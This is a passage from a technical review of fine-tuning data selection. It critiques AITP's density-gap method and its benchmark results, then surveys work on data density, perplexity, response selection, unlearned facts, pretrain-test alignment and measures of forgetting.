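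The ratio rule avoids this problem because the units cancel, but a cut-off of 1.0 is lenient. It treats regions where pretraining text is 1% denser the same as regions where pretraining text is a hundred times denser. If the two datasets had identical distributions, estimation error alone would put roughly half of the documents past the cut-off. Both rules also depend on a two-dimensional PCA map, which can hide real gaps for the reasons given in the previous section.

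### What lies in the dense regions

Liang and colleagues describe the dense regions of Dolma as code, scientific literature and general text, and print a document from each. The code example is the Python file with study notes on regularisation. The scientific example is the LaTeX source of a particle-physics paper about measuring luminosity at two electron-positron colliders. The general text example is a worked school exercise that calculates the height of a bridge, 122.5 metres, from the 5 seconds a dropped marble takes to hit the water.

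The dense region of Tulu v2 consists of few-shot classification prompts, which contain several solved cases followed by an unsolved one. One example is the tweets with sentiment labels. In another, from an area where Tulu v2 is denser than Dolma, the model is given several app reviews and has to say whether it would recommend each app to a friend.

Other kinds of text are more common in both datasets. Papers account for under 1% of Dolma's documents, and ShareGPT conversations outnumber all the Flan examples in Tulu v2. But density depends on how alike the texts are as well as how many there are. Physics papers in LaTeX share their commands, layout and much of their vocabulary, so they sit close together, as do prompts built from one template. Ordinary web pages are far more numerous, but they cover so many subjects that they form few dense regions on the map.

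The printed examples suggest that Tulu v2 has gaps in both format and topic. Tulu v2 contains code and scientific papers, so a raw notebook or a LaTeX file may look unfamiliar mainly because of its layout. But the marble exercise is already a question with an answer, as is an exercise about a stretched spring that Liang and colleagues give as an example of text that is denser in Dolma. Layout is a less likely explanation for these exercises, and Tulu v2 may be short of mechanics problems. Ten examples are too few to show how much of the selected text reflects each kind of gap.

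The two datasets also overlap. According to Ai2, version 1.7 of Dolma added arXiv papers, Stack Exchange and Flan to a corpus that had been mostly web text. The LaTeX example suggests that Liang and colleagues sampled this version or a later one. If so, the model had already trained on Flan tasks in pretraining, and the densest part of the fine-tuning set was fairly familiar material.

### Turning documents into training examples

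Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger model than OLMo, converted the selected documents in three steps:

1. It wrote two questions about each document. The questions had to differ from each other and make sense to someone who had not seen the text.
2. It scored each question from 1 to 10 for quality and for difficulty, and noted whether answering it needed information that the question left out. A plain statement with no question in it was to get 1 or 2 for quality.
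3. It answered the questions that passed, with the document as background and instructions to give a complete solution in clear steps.

The study notes give L1 regularisation a single line, but the answer written from them runs to several paragraphs, most of which Qwen presumably supplied from its own knowledge. Each new example therefore adds both a subject from a gap and a stronger model's explanation, and either could raise a benchmark score.

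### The gains on OLMo

Liang and colleagues report results on eight benchmarks. The table shows the OLMo baseline and the main AITP run, which used bge-m3 and the low-density rule. The IFEval figure is the average of its four scores.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Baseline | AITP | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Obeying checkable instructions, such as a word limit | 42.7 | 44.8 | +2.1 |
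| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects | 52.9 | 55.7 | +2.8 |
| ARC | School science, multiple choice | 63.7 | 76.6 | +12.9 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 17.7 | 24.8 | +7.1 |
| HumanEval | Writing short Python functions | 26.8 | 28.1 | +1.3 |
| MBPP | Writing short Python programs | 43.9 | 44.2 | +0.3 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the most plausible continuation | 60.4 | 65.0 | +4.6 |
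| GSM8K | School mathematics word problems | 26.8 | 30.9 | +4.1 |

The published average rises from 42.1 to 45.9, a gain of 3.8 points. The gains for the other two families were much smaller, at 1.1 points for MAP-Neo and 0.9 for Pythia. The other combinations of embedding model and selection rule gave OLMo broadly similar gains. (The running text of the paper mislabels two of these variants, but averages recomputed from the individual scores agree with its table of results.)

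ARC and GPQA supply almost half of the OLMo gain, and the GPQA part is almost worthless as evidence. The published GPQA scores are all multiples of 1/198, which matches the 198 questions in the benchmark's "Diamond" subset, so the baseline got 35 right and the AITP model got 49. Each question has four options, so guessing would get 49.5 right on average. Bad luck is unlikely to explain a baseline score so far below this. The baseline may often have failed to answer in a form that the scoring program could read. Training that fixed this would raise the score without adding any knowledge of science.

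The ARC gain is more substantial, but the main run's gain was larger than average. Liang and colleagues did eleven runs, including the main one, with different amounts of new data. The main run's ARC score of 76.6 was the highest, and the average gain was about 9 points.

AITP's coding results are weak, even though the method identified code as a dense region of the pretraining data. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, the OLMo model solved two more problems than the baseline, and MAP-Neo solved ten fewer, a drop of 6.1 points. Neither change is large compared with the sampling error of such a small test, so AITP hasn't been shown to help or harm coding.

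### How much new data helps

The eleven runs added rewritten text equal to between 1% and 70% of the original set. The table below shows a selection of them. The IFEval column gives the share of prompts for which the model followed every instruction, under the strict version of the check.

| New data, relative to original | Average | IFEval | MMLU | ARC | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1 | 35.3 | 52.9 | 63.7 | 17.7 |
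| 1% | 45.8 | 36.6 | 55.6 | 71.2 | 26.3 |
| 5% (main run) | 45.9 | 38.6 | 55.7 | 76.6 | 24.8 |
| 7% | 45.0 | 38.5 | 54.9 | 71.5 | 18.7 |
| 10% | 45.8 | 37.2 | 55.4 | 71.9 | 29.3 |
| 40% | 45.6 | 36.2 | 55.9 | 73.6 | 29.3 |
| 70% | 43.8 | 34.2 | 55.5 | 74.2 | 27.3 |

Nearly all of the gain on MMLU and ARC comes with the first 1%, about 3,300 examples, after which scores stay roughly level. If the model improved by gradually covering more of the missing subjects, ten times as many examples should have helped more. So few examples can hardly have taught the model much science, but they may have changed how it answers, which a little data can do.

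The baseline could also explain part of the jump. It appears to be Ai2's released model *OLMo-7B-0724-SFT-hf* (2024), which was trained on a version of Tulu v2 adapted for OLMo. Liang and colleagues used the same learning rate, number of passes and maximum length as Ai2, but differences in software or in the exact version of the data can still shift scores. Any such shift would affect every row except the first. A baseline trained from the same starting point, in the same way, on the original examples alone would remove this uncertainty.

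Liang and colleagues attribute the decline at higher proportions to the lower quality of the rewritten examples. The IFEval scores support this explanation, falling fairly steadily from 38.6 at 5% to 34.2 at 70%, which is below the baseline. The drop in the overall average at 70% is weaker evidence, because the change from 60% comes entirely from MBPP, which falls from 46.3 to 35.0, while the average of the other columns stays the same. Unlike the other eleven MBPP scores, 35.00% doesn't correspond to a whole number of problems out of 378, so it may come from a different version of the test or a typing error.

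The same runs give a rough idea of the noise. Between 7% and 10%, the number of correct GPQA answers rises from 37 to 58, which alone shifts the average by about a point, as much as the entire gain for MAP-Neo or Pythia. The OLMo gain is larger than this fluctuation, and all eleven runs beat the baseline by at least 1.7 points.

### The two ablations

Adding examples makes the dataset larger, which could help by itself. To test this, Liang and colleagues trained on a random subset of the combined data that was the same size as the original set. The gain fell from 3.8 points to 2.1.

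They also tested whether the gain came from distillation, that is, from OLMo learning from the stronger model's answers. They kept the rewritten gap texts but replaced the original fine-tuning examples with rewritten ones from the same distribution. The average fell 0.6 points below the baseline, and they concluded that distillation was not responsible.

The four IFEval scores count as four of the eleven columns in every published average. Counting IFEval once changes the picture:

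| Training data | Published average | IFEval counted once | Also without ARC and GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plus rewritten gap texts | +3.8 | +4.4 | +2.5 |
| The same, cut to the original size | +2.1 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Everything rewritten | −0.6 | +0.7 | −0.4 |

At equal size, the gain outside the two science exams almost disappears. MMLU and GSM8K scores rise, HumanEval and HellaSwag scores fall, and the changes roughly cancel. Science is one of the subjects AITP set out to add, so a gain concentrated there could be expected. That argument is fair for ARC, but it doesn't hold for GPQA.

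The 1.7-point fall also seems too large for such a small cut in data. If the combined set was the one from the main run, it was 5% larger than the original, so cutting it to the original's size removed only about one example in 21. Run-to-run variation is a more likely cause than dataset size, in which case the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of size.

The distillation result is even harder to interpret because the average combines large gains and losses, and its sign depends on how often one counts IFEval. GSM8K rose by 14.1 points, while IFEval fell by about 4 and HellaSwag by about 7. The GSM8K gain suggests that OLMo learned something from Qwen's answers, perhaps to work through problems step by step. The experiment also replaced the original answers, whereas AITP keeps them and adds to them. Losing good examples could easily hide a benefit from Qwen's answers. This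 run also included the gap texts, but ARC rose by only 4.1 points, so including them isn't enough to produce the large ARC gain.

### The comparison that is missing

AITP's central claim is that the choice of pretraining documents to rewrite matters. Testing this requires training a model on the original data plus the same number of randomly chosen Dolma documents, rewritten with the same prompts and filtered by the same scores, which Liang and colleagues didn't do. If random documents gave the same gain, the embeddings, density estimates and selection rules would have contributed nothing, and the useful step would be adding a few thousand well-explained questions on assorted subjects.

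A better test would use five training sets:

| Added to the original examples | What it would isolate |
|---|---|
| Nothing, with the model retrained | Differences in software and training |
| New questions like those in Tulu v2, answered by Qwen | Learning from a stronger model |
| Random Dolma documents, rewritten | Bringing in pretraining subjects at all |
| Documents from the gaps, rewritten | Choosing the gaps |
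| Documents from areas where Tulu v2 is already dense, rewritten | Whether the location matters in the opposite direction |

Each set needs several training runs. The average score had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points across the five runs that added between 1% and 10%. If that is typical, five runs per set, or 25 fine-tuning runs of a 7-billion-parameter model in total, would be enough to detect differences of around half a point. Testing the models on questions from the gaps themselves would also be more informative than using general benchmarks, because if gap-filling works as described, a model given mechanics problems should improve most on mechanics.

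A positive result at this scale might not carry over to larger models. Liang and colleagues tested no models above 12 billion parameters. When Ivison and colleagues replaced an earlier Tulu mixture with Tulu v2, the average score rose by 6.4 points for a 7-billion-parameter model but by only 0.9 points for a 70-billion-parameter model. They suggest that the quality of instruction data may matter less as models grow.

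### Later work on filling gaps

No independent replication of AITP seems to have appeared by October 2026. Several later projects address related problems, but they either define a gap differently or don't use the concept.

*Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data* (2026) starts from what the developer wants the model to do. Its method, GoalCover, breaks a task into subgoals and scores each training example for how well it serves them. A gap is a subgoal that the fine-tuning data cover poorly, regardless of how well the pretraining corpus covers it. The test task is summarising government reports for financial insights, with 9,216 original training examples. The experiment compares a random sample of reports with a sample filtered by the subgoal scores, and then adds synthetic examples to each. The random sample provides a control for the filtering step, which AITP lacks. However,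 all the synthetic examples target the subgoals, so the experiment can't separate the effect of targeting from the effect of adding synthetic data.

*FineInstructions* (2026) converts pretraining text into instructions on a scale that makes searching for gaps largely unnecessary. It matched documents to instruction templates and filled in the details, producing about 1.08 billion instructions from one pretraining dataset. These used 4.3 million templates, none of which accounts for more than 0.09% of the total. A dataset made this way should follow the subjects of the pretraining corpus fairly closely. However, the variety of requests, measured by the number of distinct templates, grows only as the number of documents to the power 0.24, so doubling it takes about 18 times as many documents.

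Covering more subjects may also be too narrow a goal. *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets* (2025) argues that automatic methods for extracting instructions from web text offer little control over either coverage or difficulty, and proposes a way to expand both together. AITP scores the difficulty of its questions but uses density only to choose their subjects. Its question about the atoms in carbon dioxide can fill a gap in the coverage of chemistry and still teach a 7-billion-parameter model nothing it didn't learn in pretraining.

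## Whether data density predicts what a model can do

Filling a coverage gap is worth the effort only if training text near a question makes a model better at answering it. AITP's benchmark gains don't show whether this happens, because none of its runs added randomly chosen documents for comparison. Several studies that test the link directly suggest that density works well for detecting leaked test questions but predicts accuracy poorly on ordinary benchmarks, where the model's own probabilities are often more useful.

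### Planting copies of test questions

Kirchenbauer and colleagues began with a case where they controlled the density, using the same planted questions they had used to check their embedding model. They chose these 1,000 questions from the 14,042 in the MMLU test set and had GPT-4 Turbo paraphrase them. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the usual multiple-choice training questions plus up to three paraphrases of each chosen question, with or without an exact copy.

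Accuracy on the chosen questions rose with the number of planted texts. In a regression that controlled for each question's length, subject and difficulty, an exact copy multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.87. That would raise a 50% chance of a correct answer to about 65%. Going from no paraphrases to three multiplied the odds by about 1.76, so three paraphrases helped about as much as one exact copy.

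Density at a bandwidth of 0.1 rose along with accuracy, and the two estimates agree fairly well. The regression on density gives a rise of 56,780 in the log odds per unit of density. One exact copy among 100,000 texts adds 1/100,000 to an unnormalised density, which predicts a rise of 0.57, while the direct estimate for a copy is 0.63. (The standard error published for the density coefficient is implausibly small, perhaps because the fitting routine did not converge. The matching result for perplexity looks normal.)

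This agreement is only weak evidence that density predicts what a model can do. At such a narrow bandwidth the estimate mostly counts near copies, and training on near copies of a test is well known to help with the test. Even so, the benefit was limited, since a model trained only on the test questions needed about 30 passes through them to approach a perfect score.

Another of their experiments more closely resembled a real coverage gap. They labelled each fine-tuning question with the subject of the test questions nearest to it, then trained four models, each without the data for one broad subject. Density around the missing subject's test questions fell as expected, but accuracy changed little and inconsistently. Leaving out mathematics had an unexpectedly large effect on biology.

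Kirchenbauer and colleagues call the result inconclusive. Each cut removed only 2,000 to 4,000 questions, and Llama 2 had presumably learned most of what it knew about these subjects in pretraining. The second point also applies to any coverage gap, since the pretraining corpus is dense there by definition.

### Natural variation in the pretraining corpus

Planted copies produce extreme differences in density. To study ordinary ones, the same team compared the perplexity of texts under Pythia 6.9B with the density of the Pile around them. They used 10,000 passages from the Pile itself, the MMLU test questions, and 10,000 questions from OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with reference answers. The table shows where perplexity was reliably lower:

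| Text whose perplexity they measured | Where the nearest 1,000 passages are denser | Where the nearest ten passages are closer |
|---|---|---|
| Pile passages | Yes | Yes |
| MMLU questions | No (p = .95) | Yes |
| Correct answers to MMLU questions | Yes | Yes |
| OpenOrca questions | Yes | Yes |
| OpenOrca answers | No | No |

The effects were small. For the Pile passages, part of the relation may come from boilerplate such as licence notices, which has many near copies and is easy to predict. Density measured against random passages gave a noisy trend in the opposite direction, with slightly higher perplexity where density was higher.

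For the MMLU questions, whether data density is related to perplexity depends on how density is measured. A kernel density over 1,000 neighbours is unrelated to perplexity, but the average distance to ten neighbours, computed from the same vectors, is clearly related to it. This may be because the closest ten passages can be about the question's exact subject, while most of the closest 1,000 share only its general vocabulary. A study that reports only one measure and finds no relation has therefore not ruled one out.

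None of these pretraining tests measured accuracy. The probability a model assigns to the correct answer can rise while the model still picks a wrong one. For example, if the correct option rises from 0.10 to 0.15 and a wrong option rises from 0.12 to 0.25, perplexity on the correct answer falls, but the model still gets the question wrong.

### Similarity and benchmark scores

Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023), in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, did measure accuracy. They started with a task in which only the similarity to the pretraining data changes. The model classifies forum posts by whether they come from a forum about bicycles or one about theoretical computer science. They translated the posts from English into other languages, which makes them less similar to the mostly English Pile without changing the question. Pythia 6.9B was most accurate in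 English, and its accuracy declined smoothly as they translated more of each post.

They then kept the same posts but asked whether the author had posted before or after noon. Accuracy fell to chance, even though the posts were just as similar to the Pile. Task difficulty can therefore vary a great deal while the text stays in the same dense region, because an embedding of the post carries no information about which question someone will ask about it.

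Their main test uses BIG-bench Lite, a varied set of tasks meant to be hard for language models. They correlated task scores with six measures of similarity, including MAUVE, the frequencies of token pairs, similarity to the closest pretraining documents, and perplexity. They tested three models, two of them both with and without worked examples in the prompt, for a total of 30 correlations. None was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

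The test behind that null result could easily have missed a moderate relation. The published p-values correspond to about 16 tasks, and with so few, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.7 in magnitude to pass the corrected threshold. The largest came close. For Flan-T5 XL, a model fine-tuned on more than 1,800 tasks, scores had a correlation of −0.67 with the divergence in token-pair frequencies, so the model tended to do better on tasks worded more like the pretraining corpus.

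The comparison within tasks is more persuasive, because it removes most of the variation in difficulty. The BIG-bench questions that Pythia answered correctly were not significantly closer to any document in the Pile than the ones it got wrong. Yauney and colleagues also fine-tuned a T5 model on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The model's accuracy on an example was unrelated to the example's similarity to either the pretraining corpus or the fine-tuning data.

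The measures didn't agree with each other either. MAUVE and similarity to the closest document should rise together if both reflect closeness to the corpus, but their correlation across tasks was −0.48 for one pretraining corpus and −0.38 for the other. With 16 tasks, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, but they give no reason to think that one measure can stand in for another.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues were more optimistic about density, and suggested that the right measure could explain a significant part of a model's performance. The two studies differ in several ways:

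| | Kirchenbauer and colleagues | Yauney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text behind each vector | A 50-word passage | A document |
| Main summary | Kernel density or average distance over many neighbours | Similarity to the closest document, among others |
| What they tried to predict | Perplexity, with accuracy only for planted copies | Accuracy |
| What they compared | Individual texts, 10,000 or more at a time | About 16 tasks, and examples within tasks |

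Using shorter passages might explain some of the disagreement, but Kirchenbauer and colleagues did not vary passage length. The difference in the outcomes measured seems more important. Text similar to familiar text is somewhat easier to predict, but the forum experiment shows why questions about it need not be easier to answer, so both findings can be correct. A direct check would be to relate passage-level density to accuracy on questions that had not leaked.

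Yauney and colleagues add that they tested no model above about 7 billion parameters, and that their benchmarks may all be so similar to web text that the remaining differences don't matter. Results could be quite different for a task in a language or notation almost absent from the corpus, as they were for the translated posts.

### Perplexity of the fine-tuning data

Someone choosing a fine-tuning dataset wants to predict how much training on it will improve a model. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 1,070 training runs. The runs combined 12 base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with 10 datasets covering general instructions, code, mathematics and older language tasks, mostly using 1,000 examples per dataset. The study measured how the models' scores changed on 12 benchmarks.

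Datasets with lower perplexity under the base model tended to produce larger gains across many of the models and benchmarks. Similarity between the training data and the benchmark, measured with BERTScore, was a much weaker predictor. BERTScore matches the words of two texts using BERT's vectors. Its correlation with the average gain was 0.112, which would account for about 1% of the variation and is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

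This is compatible with the failure of perplexity in the BIG-bench test. Yauney and colleagues tried to predict the score from perplexity on the test questions, while Harada and colleagues tried to predict the improvement from perplexity on the training examples. A model may have low perplexity on the training examples and still have much to learn about answering in the form a benchmark requires.

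Subject matter did have some effect, since mathematics data raised mathematics scores most and one of the code datasets helped with coding. BERTScore may be too coarse to detect this. The study also compared training data with benchmarks, not with the pretraining corpus, so it does not directly test the density ratio between the two training stages.

With only ten datasets, it is hard to separate the effect of perplexity from other differences between them. Three came from Flan, which lowered most scores, and two of these have very short examples, averaging 22 and 42 words. Short texts tend to have higher perplexity because the model has less context. If the Flan subsets had the highest perplexity, the correlation could partly reflect the harm done by terse answers. Harada and colleagues found only a modest relation between length and gains, which is evidence against this explanation but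 does not rule it out.

They also found that a dataset's effect depended heavily on the model. Two datasets could have similar effects on one model and conflicting effects on another, which is a reason to use a measure computed separately for each base model.

### Which perplexity to compute

The perplexity of a fine-tuning example can be computed over the prompt, the response, or both. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) measured the average log-probability per token on Tulu v2 for base models from three families. Every model assigned lower probability to prompts than to responses given the prompt. Pooling the two would therefore make a dataset with long prompts look unfamiliar, even though standard fine-tuning doesn't train the model to produce prompts. The perplexity of the response given the prompt is the better default.

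That number still combines two things, how ordinary the response is and how much the prompt helps to predict it. Instruction-following difficulty (IFD), which *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) uses alongside perplexity, separates them with a ratio:

$$\mathrm{IFD}(x,y)=\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y)},$$

where PPL(y | x) is the perplexity of response y after instruction x, and PPL(y) is its perplexity with no instruction. Suppose two responses both have a perplexity of 4 after their instructions. Without them, a recipe has a perplexity of 10 and a stock refusal has 4.2. The IFD is 0.40 for the recipe and 0.95 for the refusal, because the refusal is about as likely whatever the user asked. Perplexity alone would rate them as equally familiar.

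### Choosing responses the model finds likely

Comparing whole datasets mixes up the effects of prompts and responses. GRAPE, the selection method from *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, avoids this by keeping the prompts fixed and choosing only among responses. In the main controlled experiment, the prompts came from UltraInteract, a set of about 80,800 problems in coding, mathematics and logic. Other models wrote about ten more responses to each problem, and a filter checked the final answers.

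The table gives average scores over nine coding and mathematics tests. The last figure for Llama follows from the published differences.

| Responses used for training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Those in the original dataset | 32.7 | 36.8 |
| Those of the strongest model, Llama 3.1 405B | 32.7 | 38.8 |
| Three times as many, chosen at random | 32.7 | 31.7 |
| The likeliest under the base model | 36.3 | 41.5 |

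For both models, the most likely responses worked better than the strongest model's responses. Since the new responses had passed an answer check, the advantage probably comes from how they reach the answer. Llama's low score with three times the data calls for some caution, because nearly half of the fall from the original dataset comes from one test, solving MATH problems by writing programs. The score on that test dropped from 31.0 to 11.2, which could be due to a change in output format.

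The method also worked on existing data. The team gathered 350,400 instructions with about 1.03 million responses from the Tulu 3 and Olmo 2 collections. Training on the responses the method selected beat training on all the available data by up to 6.1%, and training on low-probability responses to the same instructions hurt performance.

Anyone copying the method should decide whether to adjust for response length. The total probability of a response shrinks with every token, so ranking by it favours short responses. For example, a 100-token response with a typical token probability of 0.80 has a log-probability of about −22.3. A 150-token response with a typical token probability of 0.85 has a log-probability of about −24.4, so it ranks lower even though its tokens are typically more probable. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens reverses the order.

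Likelihood can't be the only goal, because a model has nothing to learn from a response it already predicts perfectly. Shen and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning mostly trains on tokens the model already predicts well, and that these outweigh the few that determine whether the reasoning is right. They favour methods that give the easy tokens less weight.

Each easy token has a small effect, so the argument depends on how many there are. Training pushes up the score of the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its current probability. Two hundred tokens with p = 0.99 receive a total push of 2.0, and two tokens with p = 0.10 receive 1.8. The easy tokens can make up about half of the total, although their pushes point in many directions and partly cancel.

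The two positions are more compatible than they seem. GRAPE takes its responses from other models, and the GRAPE paper warns that training a base model only on its own samples could reinforce its biases and stop it from learning anything new. A likely response can still contain a few unlikely tokens that matter. The results support choosing the most natural wording of a correct solution, which is different from choosing the easiest problems.

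### Facts the model does not know

Sometimes the unlikely tokens state a fact the base model never learned. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked a base model each factual question many times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets with different proportions of unknown facts.

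The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than those it already knew. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers about facts it had known before fine-tuning. Stopping training before the model had fitted the unknown examples avoided much of the damage. A likely explanation is that the model learns from these examples to state things it has no basis for. Shen and colleagues point to newer fine-tuning methods, such as SEAT, that aim to preserve a model's awareness of what it doesn't know.

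A density map can't identify such facts. The statement that a minor footballer was born in Leeds has almost the same embedding as the statement that he was born in Derby, and both may lie in a dense region of football biographies. Whether the model gives the right town depends on a few particular documents rather than on how much football text surrounds them.

Average perplexity is not much better for detecting facts the model hasn't learned. A 60-token response in which 59 tokens have a loss of 0.5 each and one token, the birthplace, has a loss of 7 has a perplexity of 1.84. If the model had learned the birthplace and that token also had a loss of 0.5, the perplexity would be 1.65. Differences in wording could easily produce a gap of that size, so a method like GRAPE may well select a fluent response containing a fact the model hasn't learned. Prompting the base model with the question and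 checking its answers is more reliable.

### When a perfect match is not the best

People who measure the gap between two corpora often assume that the ideal gap is zero. Theory gives some reason to doubt this. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, analyse a model simple enough to solve exactly. In-context learning means working out a task from examples in the prompt, without any further training. Here each prompt contains pairs of an input x and a number y, with

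$$y=\langle x,w\rangle+\text{noise},$$

and the model has to infer the hidden vector w and predict y for a new x. Each w is a different task. The pretraining tasks come from a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix C_train, and the test tasks from one with covariance C_test. These matrices record how much the tasks vary in each direction.

The test error splits into a part that ignores how the directions of the two distributions line up and a part that measures their misalignment. A simplified version of the second part, in d dimensions, is

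$$\frac{1}{d}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(C_{\text{test}}\,C_{\text{train}}^{-1}\right).$$

It is large when the test tasks vary in directions that were rare in pretraining. With two dimensions and pretraining variances of 1.6 and 0.4, it takes these values:

| Variances of the test tasks | Misalignment |
|---|---|
| 1.6 and 0.4, the same as in pretraining | 1.0 |
| 2 and 0, all in the common direction | 0.625 |
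| 0 and 2, all in the rare direction | 2.5 |

The value is lowest when the test distribution is concentrated on what was most common in pretraining, not when it matches the pretraining distribution. The exact measure also accounts for noise and the limited number of tasks and examples. Letey and colleagues prove that it leads to the same conclusion when pretraining uses enough prompts.

Choosing pretraining tasks for a given test is the more practical problem, and matching them to the test tasks isn't always best there either. In the paper's example, the variance of the test tasks in the i-th direction is proportional to i^(−0.9), so the tenth direction has about 13% of the variance of the first. If pretraining includes few distinct tasks, the model does better when those tasks are more concentrated in the top directions than the test tasks are, because it learns a few important directions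 well instead of many badly. Too much concentration hurts performance, and the advantage shrinks as the number of distinct tasks grows.

The proof assumes Gaussian data, very high dimension and linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism that transformers use to combine tokens. Part of the result also holds in a small transformer with ordinary attention, still trained on linear regression. There, the exact measure had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the test error, and its simplified version had one of 0.96.

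Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, find a related trade-off under broader assumptions. Their analysis allows dependent sequences and heavy-tailed distributions, which give more weight to rare tasks. Heavy tails help a model recognise an unusual task at test time but make it generalise worse when pretraining data are scarce. Azizian and Hasan tested this on numerical problems, such as predicting a random process that drifts back towards an average.

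Neither analysis includes a fine-tuning stage, so they don't establish how far a fine-tuning set should differ from a pretraining corpus. They do show that a smaller mismatch can give a worse model even in a simple setting, and that the best amount of mismatch depends on how much data there is. When only a few thousand examples are available, it may be better to cover the most common requests thoroughly than to reproduce the full variety of the web.

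### Which measure to compute

The measure should follow from the prediction someone needs:

| What you want to predict | What to compute |
|---|---|
| Whether test questions leaked into the training data | Distance to the nearest few training passages, or density at a narrow bandwidth |
| How easily the base model predicts a text | Its perplexity or, without access to the model, the average distance to about ten pretraining passages |
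| Which fine-tuning set will raise scores most | Perplexity of the responses given the prompts, among sets with similar formats and lengths |
| Which of several correct responses to train on | Log-probability per token under the base model |
| Whether an example introduces an unknown fact | The base model's own answers to the question, sampled several times |
| Which subjects the fine-tuning set lacks | Density ratio, or each corpus's share of each cluster |
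| Accuracy on a particular kind of question | A test on questions of that kind |

The row on using perplexity to choose a fine-tuning set has the weakest support, because its evidence comes largely from ten datasets. Perplexity works best for cutting a long list of candidates to a few, which can then be compared in trial runs. In Harada and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took about half an hour on average, and training on 20,000 did not consistently improve accuracy.

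Density is still the right tool for listing subjects missing from the fine-tuning data, because perplexity on the fine-tuning examples can't reveal them. Before writing new examples for a missing subject, it is worth asking the fine-tuned model a few dozen questions about it. If the model already answers them well, the new examples are unlikely to help.

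## Why fine-tuning on a different distribution causes forgetting

Experiments only partly support the prediction that a model first forgets the subjects its fine-tuning set leaves out. Two models trained on identical prompts can differ by almost 40 points in how much performance they lose on other tasks, depending on where the responses came from. Leaving subjects out seems to matter most when the fine-tuning text lacks much of the vocabulary in the earlier training text.

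### Measuring what a model has forgotten

One measure of forgetting is the rise in loss on held-out pretraining text. Researchers usually give it in nats, which are based on natural logarithms, so a rise of 0.1 nats multiplies perplexity by e^0.1, or about 1.11. *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024) records the rise for each pretraining or instruction-tuning example separately, after fine-tuning on each of many tasks. Researchers could use figures like these to test the prediction that loss rises most on the pretraining passages where the density ratio is highest.

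Loss also depends on style. A model trained on polite conversations may assign lower probability to the clipped wording of a classified advertisement without having lost any knowledge.

The other common measure counts the questions a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, did this for nearly 30 pairs of models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. Some of these changes are only lucky guesses that later became unlucky ones, so they subtract an estimate of those. With accuracy a before training and b after it, k answer options, and F for the share of questions that went from right to wrong, the corrected figure is

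$$F_{\text{adj}}=\max\left(F-\frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-b),\;0\right).$$

The fraction estimates how many questions the model first got right by luck. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly before training and 700 afterwards, with 160 going from right to wrong and 60 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 10 points, but raw forgetting is 16%. The correction is (0.2/3) × 0.3 = 2%, which leaves 14%. (The paper's own example, with the same two accuracies, subtracts about 4 points, but its formula gives 2.)

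This correction may be too small. The formula uses the model's overall error rate, but a model that guessed at a question before training will often still be guessing afterwards, with a 75% chance of being wrong. If a model had 80% accuracy both times, knew the same facts and guessed afresh, 5% of the questions would go from right to wrong by chance, and the formula would remove only 1.3 points. Real models tend to repeat their mistakes, which reduces the problem. INTELLECT-2 still shows 1.3% forgetting after the correction, although Harmon and colleagues suspect it barely differs from its starting model. Testing an unchanged model twice would measure this noise directly.

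The corrected results for a few of the models are:

| Model and further training | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction tuning | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, instruction tuning | 6.7% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| OpenThinker2 32B, large mixed reasoning set | 2.9% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B, code | 17.7% | 6.7% |
| OpenMath2 8B, mathematics | 28.8% | 4.2% |

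Instruction tuning changed Llama 3.1 8B's answers to more than a fifth of the questions but hardly changed its average accuracy. The two models trained on a single subject lost the most, which fits the idea that narrow data cause forgetting. But part of their loss comes from a change in how they present answers, and the models in the table also differ in size, starting point and amount of training.

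### How new text changes old predictions

During fine-tuning, the gradients come only from the new data, but the parameters they change also produce the model's predictions on everything else. Let L_old and L_new be the losses on old and new text. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes the old loss by approximately

$$-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{new}}+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla L_{\text{new}}^{\top}H\,\nabla L_{\text{new}},$$

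where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss, which describes its curvature. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the first term is negative and training on new text also improves predictions on old text. If they point in opposite directions, it is positive and old predictions get worse.

After long pretraining, the gradient of the old loss should be small on average, so the second term can matter more. This term can't be negative at a minimum of the old loss. Training on new text can therefore cause forgetting even when the old and new text don't contradict each other, because it moves the parameters away from values that suited the old text.

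### Two kinds of text and one weight

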